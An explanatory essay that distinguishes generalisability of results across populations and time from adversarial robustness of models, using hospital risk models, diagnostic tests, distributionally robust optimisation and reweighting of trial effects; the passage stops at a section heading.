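# Generalisability of results across populations and time, and how it differs from adversarial robustness

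## What does it mean for a result to generalise, and for a model to be robust?

Generalisability is the extent to which a result holds in populations, settings or periods other than those studied. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which a model maintains its performance when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. Researchers use "robustness" for both, and a model can lack both.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its past patients to sort new ones into high and low risk of dying during their stay. The model puts 8 in 100 of the hospital's patients in the wrong group. At a second hospital, the same model misplaces 17 in 100 because the patients are older, though nobody has tampered with anything. Someone at the first hospital then makes small changes to two laboratory values in a dying patient's record, and the model moves that patient from the high-risk group to the low-risk one.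 Here a person caused the error on purpose, while the hospital's patient population stayed the same.

The figures are illustrative, but both kinds of failure happen in practice. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The model is a commercial program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first version of the program scored 0.84 in one health system and 0.65 in another.

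In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict death in hospital, then searched for small changes to a few entries in a patient's record that would flip the prediction. A slight change could make the network classify a dying patient as healthy, especially when the patient was already near the boundary between the two predictions. They wanted to show clinicians which measurements need the most care. Others may have worse motives. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, relays the argument that American health care gives people reasons to alter a model's inputs, for instance where insurance must cover a procedure once a patient meets set diagnostic criteria. An attacker also doesn't need to see inside the model. The method in *SurvAttack* (2024),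 which targets models that rank patients by expected time to an event, requires little more than the ability to submit records and read the outputs.

### Samples, populations and distributions

The patients whose records the first hospital used are a sample. The target population is the people, places, inputs or period to which someone wants to apply a result. For the second hospital, that is everyone it will admit. A distribution describes how often each combination of inputs and outcomes occurs in a population. It is written P(X, Y), where X is the inputs (age, blood pressure, laboratory values) and Y is the outcome (died or survived).

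Most machine learning assumes that the training data and all later data are drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this default with a cat detector that a developer trains on pictures of cats and dogs, builds into a cat door and never updates. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, note that developers justify the assumption mainly from knowledge of their field, because testing it statistically on data with many variables takes vast samples and a lot of computing.

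The assumption also explains why machine-learning researchers and epidemiologists use "generalise" differently. When machine-learning researchers say that a model generalises, they often mean only that it has low error on new cases from the same distribution as its training data. Epidemiologists who ask whether a finding generalises usually want to know whether it holds in a different distribution. The hospital model generalises only in the machine-learning sense.

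### A result is a claim, a model is a function

An analysis result is a claim about a population. "This drug lowers blood pressure by five points on average" may be true of the people in a trial and false of people in another country. A model is a function f, not a claim, so it isn't true or false of a population. It gives an output f(x) for each input x, and the same record produces the same output in any hospital.

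The two subjects meet as soon as someone asks how good the model is. Let l(f(x), y) be the loss, a number that states how bad the output f(x) is when the true outcome is y. The quantity of interest is the average loss over a whole population with distribution p, called the risk:

$$R_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\,l(f(x), y)\,]$$

Nobody has the whole population, so developers compute the average over a sample of n cases instead:

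$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The subscript p matters because f alone has no error rate. Suppose the hospital model errs on 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older ones. At the first hospital, four in five patients are under 65, so the error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. At the second, only one in five is under 65, so the same f has an error rate of 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%. The 8% error rate was a result about the first hospital's patients, and it failed to generalise to the second's, just as a drug trial's result can fail to generalise to a different population.

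Even within one population, a model's score depends on how the analyst counts its predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version of the Epic program scored 0.86 when each hospital stay was counted once, and 0.62 when each of the many predictions made during a stay was counted separately. How much performance appears to drop on new data also depends on the measure. The review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found that AUROC tends to fall only mildly when intensive-care models move to new data. It also cites a 2019 competition that used a measure rewarding timely sepsis warnings, on which models scored worse at a new hospital than if they had made no predictions.

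### Generalisability, external validity and transportability

Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, use generalisability and external validity interchangeably to mean the extent to which findings carry over to other populations, settings or time periods. They add that some of the literature calls this transportability.

Other authors distinguish "generalisability" from "transportability". Zou, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations*, use "generalisability" only when a trial's participants come from the target population, and "transportability" when they come from outside it. Their own case is one of transportability. The trial compared a programme of depression care with usual care in 150 patients who had recently had a heart attack or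 a similar emergency. The target population was the wider group of such patients in the United States, represented by health records from a separate national research programme.

In both designs Zou and colleagues want the same quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,]$$

Here Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the new care, Y(0) is the same patient's outcome without it, and the subscript T marks an average over the target population. The only difference is how participants entered the trial. After adjustment for differences between the trial's patients and the others, the estimated benefit was larger in the target population than the trial had shown, so an effect can grow as well as shrink from one population to another.

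Generalisability in the broad sense covers both designs, and transportability is the narrower case. Writers on clinical models apply the same terms to a model's accuracy. For example, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review, warns against treating strong performance on a hospital's own data as evidence of broad transportability.

### Three ways a distribution can shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, derives the three standard kinds of shift from them:

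$$P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y | X) stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labelled a cat, but the training data contained nothing like it. The older patients at the second hospital are another example, provided that patients with the same record face the same risk at both hospitals.

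**Label shift** is a change in P(Y), how common each outcome is, while P(X | Y) stays fixed. This description fits cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose 90% of people with flu run a fever and 10% of other patients do. In October, when 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 32% chance of having it. In January, when 30% have flu, the chance is 79%. Flu causes fever as often as before, but a model fitted in October will miss many cases in January.

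**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcomes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the same order can mean different things in different states. A translation program that has learned what customers mean in one state may therefore get orders wrong in another.

In the flu example, P(Y | X) rose from 32% to 79% although only the prevalence had changed, so label shift can overlap with concept shift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* avoids the overlap by requiring that P(X) stay fixed under concept shift. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that P(Y | X) change, so January's flu would count as concept shift too. It is safer to classify a shift by what stayed the same than by what changed. For instance, Freiesleben and Grote's example of label shift, COVID-19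 between 2020 and 2022, belongs under concept shift because new variants made dry cough and loss of smell less typical of the disease, which means P(X | Y) did not stay fixed.

Moving a model between hospitals seldom involves only one kind of shift. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied differed in both how common sepsis was and where it began. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% to 7.1% of visits, and 39% to 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department.

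Generalising requires some assumption about what stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the inputs look exactly as before but every "cat" is now labelled "dog". Without new labels, no method can distinguish this case from one in which nothing has changed.

### Robustness as a relation with four places

"This model is robust" is an incomplete statement, in the way that "this bridge is strong enough" is incomplete without a load. Freiesleben and Grote complete it with four entries. The *target* is the thing that should stay stable, such as a model's error rate. The *modifier* is the thing that changes. The *domain* is the set of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how much movement in the target is acceptable. With T for the target, M for the modifier, D_M for the domain and α_T for the tolerance, T is robust to M if and only if

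$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T$$

The function d_T measures the distance between two values of the target. The notation do(M) = m, from the study of causation, means that something sets the modifier to the value m. The definition concerns the value the target would take if this happened, even if it never does.

The hospital model, with an error rate of 8% at home, fills the four places like this:

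| | Benign shift | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Error rate | Error rate |
| Modifier | Distribution of the records the model receives | Distribution of the records the model receives |
| Domain | The patient populations of five named hospitals | Every result of changing at most two laboratory values per record, each by at most 5% |
| Tolerance | A change of 5 percentage points | A change of 5 percentage points |

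If the second hospital is one of the five, its 17% error rate is enough to show that the result does not generalise across them, since the rate has moved by 9 points. The model fails against the attack if any permitted set of changes would lift the error rate above 13%, even if nobody ever finds that set. The columns differ only in domain, but the domains are of different kinds. The choice of hospital does not depend on the model's mistakes, whereas an attacker searches the permitted changes for the most damaging ones.

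The words "for all" in the formula give every change in the domain equal weight, so one odd hospital among a hundred is enough to make a model non-robust, however unlikely the model is to run there. This suits attacks, because an attacker looks for the worst case. It can be too strict for benign shifts, where a buyer may care more about the typical hospital. Freiesleben and Grote leave the weighing of likely against unlikely changes to a separate tool, uncertainty quantification. The formula also measures only how much performance changes, so a model that guesses at random passes because it is wrong half the time everywhere. Freiesleben and Grote therefore hold that robustness is worth analysing only once a model already performs well on its own distribution.

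The user chooses the domain and the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much smaller tolerance for a clinical model than for a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A domain that includes every possible change is useless, because every model performs worse on some distributions.

Asking whether a model is robust to a benign shift in population is the same as asking whether its accuracy figure generalises to the new population. But generalisability also applies to results that aren't about a model's performance. The average effect of depression care in a trial, for example, may or may not generalise, but it has no input that an attacker could alter to get a different output.

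Scientists also call a finding "robust" when it survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. The Turing Way, a handbook on reproducible research, uses this definition and gives the example of pipelines in two programming languages, R and Python, that reach a similar answer. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 claims, one per published study. According to Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions*, 74% of the 504 reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but all the analysts agreed with it in only 34% of the studies. These reanalyses vary the analyst's choices but use data from the same people, so a finding can pass every reanalysis and still fail in another country.

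## How does a benign shift differ from an attack?

A benign shift and an attack can both raise a model's average loss, but they do so over different cases. For a benign shift, the quantity to compute is the risk from the previous section, with the new population's distribution Q in place of the old one:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,l(f(x), y)\,]$$

As before, l(f(x), y) is the loss of the model f on a case with inputs x and true outcome y. Q may differ in any way from P, the distribution of the population that supplied the data, but Q does not depend on f. For example, the second hospital admits the same patients whichever model it buys.

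In an attack the cases still come from P, and someone then moves each one to wherever this particular model does worst. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field, use this average as the target for training a robust model:

$$R_{adv}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{r \in C}\, l(f(x + r),\, y)\Big]$$

Here, r is a change to one case's inputs, and C is the set of permitted changes, often all those up to some size ε. The maximum is reached at the r in C that gives this f its greatest loss, so both the input and the score depend on f. The choice of C is part of the threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The outcome y stays the same because altering a patient's record doesn't change whether the patient dies. C has to be narrow enough that its changes leave y the same.

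C normally includes making no change (r = 0), so R_adv(f) can't be lower than the ordinary risk R_P(f). A model sometimes does better in a new population, so R_Q(f) can be lower than R_P(f).

### A benign shift: one test in two clinics

A diagnostic test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90 is positive for 90% of people with the disease and negative for 90% of people without it. If a specialist clinic uses the test on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom (20%) have the disease, it will be positive for 180 of those 200 and for 80 of the 800 without the disease. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is therefore 180 out of 260, or 69%.

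A family practice then uses the same test to screen 1,000 people, of whom 20 (2%) have the disease. Now 18 sick people and 98 healthy ones test positive, and the positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. With π for the prevalence, the calculation is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi)}$$

This is label shift, as in the flu example, since only the proportions of sick and healthy people have changed. Any test with the same sensitivity and specificity would have lost just as much, because the drop in prevalence had nothing to do with the test.

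The test misclassifies 10% of people in both places, so if every error counts as a loss of 1, R_Q(f) equals R_P(f). A benign shift can therefore preserve one result about a model and invalidate another. In the family practice, the test is still right nine times in ten, but a positive result no longer means you probably have the disease.

### An attack: a thousand small pushes

Now take a model that computes a score by multiplying each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative, and each input may move by at most 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each move adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the score, and together they add

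$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.5$$

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01. Each toss adds or subtracts 0.0005, and most of the pushes cancel. The average effect is zero and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is

$$\sqrt{1{,}000} \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.016$$

The attacker's total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random total grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,000 inputs, the attacker's total is √1,000, or about 32, times the random one.

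If a patient's score lies 0.3 above the cut-off for the high-risk group, the attacker can push it well below the cut-off without moving any input further than the coin tosses do. The coin tosses would push the score below the cut-off only if at least 800 of the 1,000 coins landed the way the attacker would have chosen, and the probability of that is less than 1 in 10⁸⁰.

This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale where blank paper and full ink are about 1 apart, raised the error rate to 99%. Neural networks aren't linear, but many behave almost linearly near any given input, so for these Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient, which gives the direction in which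 a small change to each pixel raises the loss. They changed a network's classification of a photograph by moving each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a random change must be roughly √d times as large as the best-chosen one to alter a linear classifier's answer, where d is the number of inputs. They extended the result to classifiers whose boundary between two answers curves only slightly. They also studied attackers with partial control, who can pick the best change only within a randomly selected share of the possible directions. An attacker limited to one hundredth of the directions needs a change only 10 times as large as an attacker who can use all of them.

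Random changes, like coin tosses, are harmless here because they are independent of one another, but many benign changes are not independent. Suppose a new laboratory machine reads every one of the 1,000 inputs 0.01 too high. If half the weights are positive and half negative, the errors cancel and the score does not change. If all the weights are positive, the score rises by 0.5, exactly as it would under attack.

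An attack search looks for the closest input that gets a different answer. It doesn't measure how likely that input, or any of the more distant ones that also change the answer, is to occur in practice. The distance to the nearest harmful change therefore doesn't determine how often ordinary variation will do harm. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) makes this case against relying on adversarial examples to assess robustness in everyday use.

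### What changes when somebody chooses

The same input can occur in a benign shift and in an attack. A stop sign may lie flat because the wind blew it over, or because someone knocked it down so that driverless cars would miss it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) discusses both cases and uses the term "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. By this definition, an input is adversarial because of who supplied it and why.

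An adversary can also shift a whole population. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) distinguishes this worry from the more common one about tiny changes to single inputs. For example, a competitor of the test's manufacturer could try to discredit the test by sending crowds of healthy people to the specialist clinic. The positive predictive value would fall just as it did in the family practice, but this would be an attack, even though every patient's sample was genuine.

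Gilmer and colleagues explain why it matters that an attacker usually makes use of the model. Suppose an attacker decides in advance to put the same sticker in the corner of every photograph. This plan doesn't depend on the model, so it defines a fixed distribution of inputs. A developer can collect some of these photographs and train on them, as with any new population. If the attacker instead works out each change from the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to collect. Whoever moves second has the advantage. According to Gilmer and colleagues, papers on detecting attacked inputs often left the order of moves unclear, and two other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

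An attack can be fairly loosely tied to the model it fools. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that input changes computed for one network often fool another trained on the same data. A single pattern added to almost any image can also fool a given network most of the time, but somebody had to study a network to find that pattern.

A population doesn't react when someone repairs the model. Once the family doctor learns that only 2% of the people screened have the disease, the doctor can order a second test after every positive result. The disease won't become rarer in response. In the linear example, a developer who retrains the model gets new weights w₁, …, w₁₀₀₀, and the attacker simply reads off the new signs. The largest possible shift is then

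$$0.01 \times \big(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_{1000}|\big)$$

New weights help only if their sizes add up to less than before. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to raise its error, takes the attacker's reply into account from the start. (Some people also adapt to a model for their own ends without wanting it to err, which is a separate matter.)

Knowing how likely an input is to occur naturally helps in planning for a benign shift, but a rare input is no safer from an attacker who is looking for it. The family practice can use health surveys to estimate how likely a prevalence of 2% is compared with 5%, and plan for the likelier one. The pattern of coin tosses that shifts the score by the full 0.5 in the attacker's favour has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, but an attacker who knows the weights will produce it every time.

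It still makes sense to ask how likely an attack is. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* argues that a model's safety depends on whether attacks are likely enough where it is used, not just possible. An owner can make attacks less likely by keeping adversaries away from the system, without changing the model. The same argument applies to benign shifts, so a model needs to withstand the ones its users can expect. This seems right, although the likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate than a prevalence because it depends partly on how well the attack would work.

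An attack can also involve large changes. Most papers on defences limit C to small changes, which keeps the true outcome fixed and makes the mathematics manageable, but real attackers have other constraints. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and wants to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Cropping the picture or filming a television screen is enough, because viewers only need to be able to follow the fight. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can show the camera anything. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which the attacker's change had to be undetectable.

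An attacker may simply submit unaltered inputs and hope for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The hospital model from the previous section misclassifies 8% of patients, so someone who tries 20 unaltered records chosen at random has an 81% chance (1 − 0.92²⁰) of finding at least one error.

### Is an attack just another distribution?

An attack that moves every case drawn from P to its worst permitted position produces a new distribution of altered cases, P\*, with R_adv(f) = R_{P\*}(f). One could therefore say that attacks are one source of a single problem, poor performance on a distribution other than the original one.

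Li, Liu and colleagues take this view of models that process language in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023). They treat altered sentences as samples from a distribution close to the original, and study them alongside text from unfamiliar sources, such as product reviews given to a model trained on encyclopaedia articles. They hope researchers who improve a model against one kind of change will check it against the others. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) also proposes a single scheme for attacks and larger distribution shifts. Freiesleben and Grote fit both into the four-place definition from the previous section.

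There is also a theorem behind the idea. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey, prove a general result that takes this form when only the inputs can move:

$$R_{adv}(f) = \max_{Q:\; W_\infty(Q, P)\, \le\, \varepsilon} R_Q(f)$$

W_∞ is the ∞-Wasserstein distance between distributions. Among all the ways to turn P into Q by moving cases, one makes the longest single move as short as possible, and W_∞(Q, P) is the length of that move. The right-hand side is then the worst loss over all populations that someone could create from P without moving any case further than ε.

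The proof is short. In any such population, each case has moved by at most ε, so its loss can't exceed the worst loss within ε of where it began. The average over Q is therefore at most R_adv(f). And one population reaches this limit, namely P\*, in which every case sits at its own worst point. (Kuhn and colleagues need some technical conditions, for instance that the inputs lie in a bounded region.)

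So a model with a low R_adv(f) has a low loss in every population within that distance, whether an attacker or an accident caused the shift. This connects generalisability to adversarial robustness, but I would not conclude from it that they are one problem.

When a developer retrains f, the worst nearby population, P\*, changes, but the family practice's patients stay the same. Someone who faces a benign shift wants to know R_Q(f) for one particular Q. The theorem gives an upper bound on it, but that bound can be far too high. In the linear example, the attack moves the score 32 times as far as a typical run of coin tosses.

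Many benign shifts also lie outside the set. The theorem allows the inputs to change but not the outcomes, so every population in the set has the same prevalence as P. Increasing ε can't turn a clinic where 20% of patients are sick into one where 2% are. A guarantee against attacks on the inputs therefore doesn't cover the screening example, even though it is about as simple as a benign shift can be.

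Other distances allow larger sets of populations, for example by limiting the average move instead of the longest. With an average limit of 0.01, an opponent could leave 99% of cases alone and move the remaining 1% by a whole unit. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) shows that robustness under an average limit of ε is at least as demanding as robustness to attacks that move each case by at most ε, because if no case moves further than ε, the average move is also at most ε.

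*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) uses the average move to connect the two risks. Suppose that a model's error rate is Risk_A when an attacker can move each case by up to R, and that the new population lies within an average move of μ from the old one. Then its error rate in the new population satisfies

$$\text{Risk}' \le \text{Risk}_A + \frac{\mu}{R}$$

If cases move by at most μ on average, at most a fraction μ/R of them can move further than R. The bound counts all of those cases as errors and uses Risk_A for the rest. With Risk_A at 12%, R at 0.01 and μ at 0.002, the new error rate is at most 12% + 20% = 32%. Once μ is as large as R, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The user also needs to know μ, which is often uncertain when a model moves to a new hospital.

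In *Beyond Adversaries*, a talk on shifts in real use, Raghunathan objects more generally that, although a threat model can sometimes capture a shift, in many cases no convenient one describes what happens in the world. The mathematics of attacks and benign shifts overlaps, but a hospital can't use the theorem to determine which populations to prepare for.

### Worst cases without an opponent

People were preparing for the worst plausible population long before anyone attacked a neural network. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newspaper seller who must order stock before knowing the day's demand. The seller knows the mean and variance of demand but not its full distribution. Scarf looked for the order that does best under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance.

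The general method is distributionally robust optimisation. It chooses the model, or any other decision, that has the lowest worst-case risk over a set U of distributions:

$$\min_f \; \max_{Q \in U} \; R_Q(f)$$

U is called the ambiguity set. It may contain all distributions with a given average and variance, as in Scarf's problem, or all those within some distance of the data. Kuhn and colleagues place the method between the older methods of stochastic programming, which assumes that the distribution is known exactly, and robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and prepares for the single worst value.

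Suppose a health service must pick one of two tests for all its clinics. Test A is the one from before, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Test B has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.98, so it misses half of the sick but rarely alarms the healthy. Counting both kinds of error equally, their error rates are:

| Prevalence | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 15% | 10% | 9.2% |
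| 20% | 10% | 11.6% |

If prevalence in the clinics could be anywhere from 2% to 15%, test B has the lower worst-case error rate (9.2% against 10% for test A). If prevalence could be as high as 20%, test A has the lower worst-case rate (10% against 11.6%). To guard against the worst case, the health service would then use test A everywhere, although test B makes fewer errors wherever prevalence is below about 17%. At a clinic with a prevalence of 2%, using test A instead of test B more than triples the error rate.

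Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse the same trade-off for sets that contain every distribution within a radius r of the data. They ask how much worse the chosen decision does in the actual target population than the best possible decision would. Their upper bound has three parts:

$$L \cdot \min_{Q \in U_r} d(Q, Q_T) \;+\; C_2(r) \;+\; C_n$$

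In the first part, d(Q, Q_T) is the distance from a distribution Q in the set to the target Q_T, and L limits how fast the loss can change as cases change. This part shrinks as r grows and is zero once the set includes the target. The second part, C₂(r), is the added loss from guarding against more distributions, and it rises with r. The third part doesn't depend on r. A small radius may miss the target population, while a large one adds too much loss by guarding against populations that never appear.

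Earlier theory mostly bounded either the loss in the original population or the worst loss over the whole set. Li, Mao and colleagues instead measure R_Q(f), the loss in one shifted population. Distributionally robust optimisation does well by this measure when its user knows roughly how large the shift will be but not its direction. In one application, where a network of warehouses prepares for higher demand, the robust plans involve buying more stock in advance to reduce emergency orders later.

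Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem", and they mention the "fictitious adversary" used in a branch of control theory. This adversary is a mathematical device. Newspaper readers don't find out how many copies the seller has ordered and then decide not to buy one in order to hurt the seller, so keeping the order secret would make no difference to demand. By contrast, keeping a model's weights secret can make an attacker's work harder, as can limiting the number of queries or prosecuting offenders.

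The same calculation can serve either purpose. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training both as a game against an opponent and as a way to limit the average loss when random noise disturbs the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues accordingly criticise only work that claims to improve security, not the wider literature that uses worst cases for other reasons.

When there is an attacker, R_adv(f) may be too high or too low an estimate of the damage. It can be too high because it assumes that the attacker finds the worst change in C for every case, which is computationally hard in general and harder without access to the model. It can be too low because the attacker can also make changes outside C. For example, someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign could put a bag over the sign instead of working out a subtle pattern of stickers.

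## When does a finding from one population hold in another?

A treatment's average effect carries over to a new population if the treatment has the same effect on everyone, or if the people it helps most are equally common in both populations. If neither is true, the average will usually change, though researchers can sometimes calculate the new average from the original data. In this work, findings fail to carry over because people, places and procedures differ, not because of an attacker.

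### Effect modification

A characteristic is an effect modifier if the size of a treatment's effect depends on it. CODIACS, the trial of depression care that Zou and colleagues analysed, measured symptoms with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, where higher scores are worse. Women's scores fell by 9.8 points with the new care and by 5.2 points with usual care, a difference of 4.6. Men's fell by 7.4 and 6.8 points, a difference of 0.6. Sex therefore looks like an effect modifier, though with 150 patients some of the gap between women and men may be due to chance.

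A characteristic can predict the outcome without modifying the effect. Older people tend to have higher blood pressure than younger people, but a drug might lower it by the same amount in both. In that case, the effect measured in a trial of younger people also holds for older people.

Whether something is a modifier also depends on how the analyst measures the effect. If a drug halves everyone's risk of stroke, one group's risk might fall from 20% to 10% and another's from 2% to 1%. The relative effect is the same in both groups, but the absolute effect is ten times as large in the first.

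### The reweighting formula

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in the young and 2 points in the old. In a trial where 70% of participants are young, the average effect is

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 7.6$$

In a target population where 30% of people are young, it is

$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 2 = 4.4$$

The drug has the same effect on each person as before, but a health service that relied on the trial's average would overestimate the drug's average effect by 3.2 points.

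To derive the general formula, let g stand for a group, such as the young, and P_T(g) for its share of the target population. As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment. The average over a population is the average of its groups' averages, weighted by their shares:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[Y(1)-Y(0)] = \sum_g P_T(g)\;\mathbb{E}_T[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid g]$$

Nobody has run the trial in the target population, so the group effects on the right are unknown. The key step is to assume that they equal the group effects in the trial. Because the trial assigned treatment at random, its treated and untreated members of a group are comparable, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the group's effect. This gives

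$$\sum_g P_T(g)\,\big(\bar{Y}_{1g} - \bar{Y}_{0g}\big)$$

where the two bars are the average outcomes of treated and untreated participants in group g. The formula takes outcomes only from the trial. From the target population it needs nothing but the group shares.

An analyst can get the same answer by weighting individual participants. Each participant's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the trial, which is 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 for the young and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 for the old. In a trial of 100 people, the 70 young participants then count as 30 and the 30 old ones count as 70. Because the weighted result depends mostly on the 30 old participants, it is only about as precise as an unweighted result from 57 people. If the trial had included only 5 old people, each would need a weight of 14, and the result would be about as precise as an unweighted one from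 10 people.

Real studies adjust for many characteristics, and just twelve yes-or-no characteristics make 4,096 groups, most of them empty in any trial. Analysts therefore model the probability that someone with given characteristics took part, and give the most weight to participants whose characteristics made them unlikely to do so. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* applies this method to a trial in Zambia and South Africa, and compares participants with the respondents to population surveys before and after weighting. This comparison can show that the weighted participants match the population on the measured characteristics, but they may still differ on others.

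The main alternative to reweighting is regression. The analyst fits a model of the outcome to the trial's data, uses it to predict the outcome of each person in the target sample with and without treatment, and averages the differences. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on simulated experiments. In the simulation, AI assistance in code review helps inexperienced programmers most, and they are also the easiest to recruit. Over 50 runs with about 175 participants each, the plain difference between treated and untreated participants greatly overstated the true effect. Both methods gave estimates close to the true effect, but the reweighted estimates varied much more from run to run.

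### What the formula assumes

The group effects in the trial equal those in the target population only if the analyst has measured every modifier whose frequency differs within the groups. Suppose a gene variant makes the drug work better in young people, lowering blood pressure by 12 points in young carriers and 4 points in other young people. Three-quarters of the trial's young participants carry it, so their average effect is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10, as before. In the target population only a quarter of the young carry it, and their average effect is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6. The true average in the target population is then

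$$0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 2 = 3.2$$

and the predicted 4.4 is too high. If nobody tested for the variant, neither the trial's results nor the target population's age figures would reveal the error. The prediction would have been right if the variant were equally common among young people in both populations, even though it would still be a modifier.

Often the trial recorded a modifier but the target population's records leave it out. The analyst can then try every possible value. If c is the share of carriers among the target population's young people, the average effect is

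$$0.3 \times (4 + 8c) + 0.7 \times 2 = 2.6 + 2.4c$$

so it must lie between 2.6 and 5.0. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* develops methods for this situation. When the trial didn't record the modifier either, the analyst also has to guess how strongly it changes the effect.

The trial must also include people from every group in the target population. If all its participants were young, the formula would require the effect in older people, which nobody had measured. Frattini and colleagues point out that no statistical method can recover the missing effect, so the result applies only to the groups the trial covered. Eligibility rules make such gaps common. According to *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials*, HIV trials would have excluded between 28% and 68% of the HIV-positive women in one cohort.

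Groups that are nearly absent from a sample are also a problem. Wang and colleagues counted the participants in genome-wide association studies, which search for links between genetic variants and traits. People of European ancestry made up 87.0% of participants but only 9.0% of the world's population, while people of African ancestry made up 1.1% and 15.5%. To match the world's population, an analyst would have to weight each participant of African ancestry by about 14 and each participant of European ancestry by about 0.1.

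Finally, the treatment and the outcome must be the same in both places. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, gives the example of an operation that clears the artery in the neck. Two large trials in the 1990s accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation was relatively effective in these trials, and its use nearly doubled afterwards. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. Adjusting for patients' age and sex would not have predicted the higher death rates, because the operation itself was riskier at those hospitals.

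### Selection diagrams

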